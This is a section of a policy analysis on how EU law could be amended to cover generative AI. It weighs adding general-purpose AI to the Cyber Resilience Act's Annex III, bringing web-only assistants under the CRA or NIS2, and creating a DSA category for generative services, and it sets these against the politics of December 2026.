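The Commission can propose an amendment without waiting for a review. Legislators took 25 months to adopt the CRA and gave companies three more years to comply. They moved faster on the AI Act amendments, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 and the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Adding new duties would probably take longer, because those amendments postponed many duties and legislators had to finish before the original dates arrived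 in August.

### What each proposal would change

#### Adding general-purpose AI to Annex III

If the Commission added general-purpose AI to the less strict of Annex III's two classes, Ostra's phone app would become an important product. Ostra would then need an outside examination unless it fully applied a harmonised standard or obtained a suitable EU cybersecurity certificate. A new category would have no standard of its own at first, so most such apps would initially need the examination.

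Little else would change. The chatbot on Ostra's website and the interface Ostra sells to other companies would stay outside the CRA, because Annex III only sorts products that the Act already covers. Marlin could still assess its travel app itself, since under Article 7 a product doesn't become important just because it contains an important one. Ostra's browser is already in Annex III. If Ostra placed an open-source model on the market, it could assess the model itself as long as it published the technical file.

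If 3,000 apps use a model through an interface, a flaw in that model could affect all of them. The stricter procedures wouldn't apply to the interface or to most of the apps, which weakens the supply-chain argument for the proposal.

The Commission would also have to show that the new category meets one of the criteria in Article 7. A general chatbot doesn't mainly protect other products, so the Commission would have to rely on the criterion for functions that an attacker could manipulate to damage many other products or harm users' security. The European Union gives the processing of personal data as an example of such a function. An assistant that reads email could plausibly meet this criterion, unlike a program that only writes poems.

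Annex III also classifies products by a single core functionality, which is hard to identify in a general-purpose tool. A category for assistants that act on a user's accounts or files would fit the Act better than one for "general-purpose AI".

If the Commission adopted the act in March 2027, nobody objected and manufacturers got the usual 12 months, the stricter procedures would start around May 2028. Small companies would pay reduced fees for the examination, but they would still have to prepare for it and wait for an assessment body with enough expertise in language models.

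Authorities could learn a good deal without any change to the annex. From December 2027 they must carry out coordinated "sweeps" of particular kinds of product, and may buy products under a cover identity to inspect them. For example, they could test 30 email assistants with the same hidden instructions to see how many leak data. If most of the self-assessed products failed, the Commission would have much better grounds for requiring outside examinations. Article 57 also allows an authority to demand changes to a product that complies with the CRA but still poses both a significant cybersecurity risk and a further risk, such as one to people's safety.

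#### Bringing web-only assistants into the CRA

Legislators would have to amend the definitions in Article 3 of the Cyber Resilience Act to cover a chatbot that people use only in a browser. Treating all remotely used software as a product would also bring in payroll websites and online games, and would duplicate much of NIS2. A narrower amendment could cover only AI services that read private data or act on a user's behalf. Ostra would then have to meet Annex I for its website's users even if it had no phone app.

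The change would close a gap for companies that have only a website, but it would be difficult to draft. The CRA is written for manufacturers that place a version of a product on the market, declare that it conforms and can later recall it. A web service may change several times a day, so legislators would have to decide which changes require a new assessment.

The Commission could instead cover many of these services through NIS2. In 2024 it adopted an implementing regulation that sets out detailed security measures for cloud providers, search engines and several other kinds of digital company. With the involvement of a committee of national representatives, it could amend that regulation to require tests for prompt injection and limits on what a manipulated assistant can do. This would be much quicker than changing the definition of a product, although most small companies would remain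 exempt.

#### Linking Article 55 of the AI Act to the CRA

Novelli and colleagues suggested that the Commission could perhaps create this link by delegated act. The final CRA doesn't allow this, because Article 61 lists every provision under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts, and Article 12, which contains the existing link for high-risk AI, is not among them. The AI Act offers no obvious alternative. The Commission can change certain parts of that Act, such as the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold, but other changes generally need legislation, according to its guidance.

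The link would save providers of the most capable models some duplicate work, but it would protect few additional users because these providers already have security duties. It would also have to be partial, because the CRA doesn't cover the security of a company's whole network. Ostra's CRA file might show that its app resists hidden instructions in emails, but it might not show whether a thief could copy the model's weights, which is one of the main risks Article 55 covers.

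A revised code of practice could let providers reuse their CRA tests as evidence for the parts of Article 55 of the AI Act that those tests cover. This could achieve most of the saving without changing either law.

#### Security duties for all general-purpose models

Ostra may sell a smaller model only through an interface and have no express duty to make it harder to manipulate. To cover this case, an amendment to the AI Act could require Ostra to test the model against known kinds of attack, reduce the weaknesses it finds and give Marlin the results.

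The burden depends on what the duty requires. Most companies could manage a requirement to test and disclose. The full Article 55 regime would be much harder on a developer with 20 employees, and a duty that covered free releases could discourage university researchers from publishing models.

Lowering the compute threshold for systemic risk would be a poor substitute. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose. If the Commission lowered the systemic-risk threshold to that level, nearly every general-purpose model would be subject to all of Article 55.

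Contracts are a more proportionate option. Customers could demand test results or require suppliers to follow ETSI's security standard for AI. A bank or a ministry could probably insist on this, but a small customer like Marlin probably couldn't. An amendment would therefore achieve something for small customers that contracts would not.

#### A DSA category for generative services

A new category would settle whether a chatbot that writes its own answers can be an intermediary. Lotte, whom a chatbot falsely called a convicted thief, could use the notice procedure whether or not the chatbot had searched the web. Companion apps and assistants without search would have duties for their answers as well as for what users upload.

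Legislators would then have to decide how to count users. Counting by model instead of by service would bring two assistants with 40 million users each under the risk duties, if they shared a model and had at least 45 million different users between them. But someone would have to collect user numbers from every company that builds on the model.

Legislators would also have to decide whether providers should get a hosting service's protection from liability in return for these duties, as Bassini and Palumbo propose. This protection could leave Lotte worse off, because she might have no claim until she had notified the provider and it had failed to act. Legislators could avoid this by imposing the duties without the protection, but small developers would then lose the proposal's main benefit to them.

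Companies would object to another layer of rules. Online services told the European Commission that overlapping obligations already take up 15–30% of their internal legal and IT resources. This estimate is rough, because these companies have an interest in lighter regulation and the Commission received only 97 responses, including those from authorities and civil society groups.

Adding the category would also take years. The original DSA was adopted 22 months after it was proposed and applied in full after 38 months. If the Commission proposed an amendment in January 2028, after its evaluation, and it followed the same timetable, the new rules would apply in March 2031.

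The Commission could address some of these risks sooner under existing law than through a revision. It could treat ChatGPT's conversations as a "related system" and require OpenAI to assess their risks. Providers of smaller assistants could join a code of conduct, but those that most need one may be the least likely to sign.

#### Removing lawful falsehoods

Legislators could extend the DSA's notice procedure from illegal content to misinformation. If a chatbot gave a user the wrong registration deadline, the user could then require the provider to act on a notice. The provider would have to decide whether the answer was false, give reasons for any restriction and, if the service is a platform, handle appeals. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 159.1 million monthly search users sent such a notice, OpenAI would have to assess about 15,900 disputed answers a month. The change could also face objections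 based on free expression.

A narrower change wouldn't require amending the DSA, because the DSA relies on other laws to determine what content is illegal. If Ireland made it illegal to publish a false voting deadline during an election, Aoife's notice would concern illegal content, at least if the chatbot counted as a hosting service. The ban would still have to respect the Charter.

For designated services, the Commission can already seek accurate sources and quick corrections under Article 35.

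### The politics in December 2026

Parliament and the Council do not appear to be considering any proposal to extend the scope of either law to generative AI. The cybersecurity bills now under negotiation mainly concern incident reports, certification and suppliers. The Commission also plans a "Digital Fitness Check" of the EU's digital laws, including the DSA, to examine how they work together and find rules to simplify. The check could clarify how these laws apply to AI but, given its aim of simplification, is unlikely to lead to large new duties.

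#### Simplification and incident reports

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several digital laws. It included a single entry point for incident reports, which ENISA would run by extending the CRA's reporting platform. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* describes the principle as "report once, share many", meaning that a company would submit one notification and the system would pass the relevant parts to each authority.

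This would help Ostra after a hidden instruction leaked a customer's emails. The company might have to report the same event under the CRA, NIS2 and the GDPR, and the entry point would cover all three. The entry point would not have covered the AI Act. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a paper from the technology industry's trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, asked legislators to add that act.

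Several member states rejected the plan because they thought the system would be complex and could endanger national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. A central database of unpatched weaknesses would attract spies, although ENISA already runs the CRA's platform.

The member states agreed a common position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They want an entry point in each country and an EU-level information point instead, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once Parliament has its own position. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June that includes cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data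 Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The dispute is about where companies send their reports, and neither outcome would settle whether each new wording of a prompt injection is a separate vulnerability. But a central system might make it easier to notice when incidents that several companies reported under different laws all came from the same model.

#### The revised Cybersecurity Act

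On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2019 Cybersecurity Act and make targeted changes to NIS2. The new Act would strengthen ENISA, speed up cybersecurity certification and create a framework for securing technology supply chains by reducing dependence on high-risk foreign suppliers in 18 critical sectors. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* summarises the proposal as covering these three areas.

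The proposal's provisions on certification matter most for generative AI. They set a default of 12 months for developing a certification scheme. Under the CRA, a product with an EU cybersecurity certificate is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, and a sufficiently demanding certificate can replace an outside examination. A scheme for AI assistants could therefore let companies show that their defences are good before a harmonised standard exists. The scheme would probably be voluntary, so it would do little about companies with weak products.

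Replacing the 2019 Act could also affect the CRA indirectly, because the CRA takes its definition of "cyber threat" from that Act. If legislators changed the definition, they could alter what counts as a vulnerability without amending the CRA. They could also use the NIS2 changes to add duties for web-only AI services, since that text is already open for negotiation.

Progress depends partly on an unrelated dispute about suppliers. Several member states asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU has the power to adopt the proposed rules, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). The Council of the EU lists the proposal among the priorities of a roadmap signed in April. Markéta Gregorová of the Greens leads Parliament's work on it. The industry committee is provisionally due to vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament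 in March, according to Tar and Newman's *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (2026).

#### Pressure from the United States

In July 2026, US lawmakers urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). They wanted him to use Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to trade practices the US government considers unfair. Three days later, Trump said the United States would investigate, and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The EU resisted the renewed pressure in August (Euronews, *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc*, 2026).

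In October, the United States warned that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (Politico, quoted in Penfrat, 2026). The warning did not mention the DSA, so it is only indirect evidence of how the United States would respond to new rules for chatbots.

The pressure has not stopped enforcement. The Commission designated ChatGPT five weeks after Trump announced the investigation, and provisionally found Meta in breach of the DSA on 3 December. The pressure may still have affected decisions that outsiders can't see, such as how quickly the Commission pursues X over information manipulation.

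Amending the DSA would carry more political risk than enforcing it. A new category for generative services would apply first to large American companies, and the US government could treat it as a trade barrier. European supporters of the law also have reason for caution, because reopening the text would let governments and companies that want weaker rules propose changes too. A delegated act on Annex III of the CRA would carry less of that risk, since Parliament and the Council could reject it but not rewrite it.
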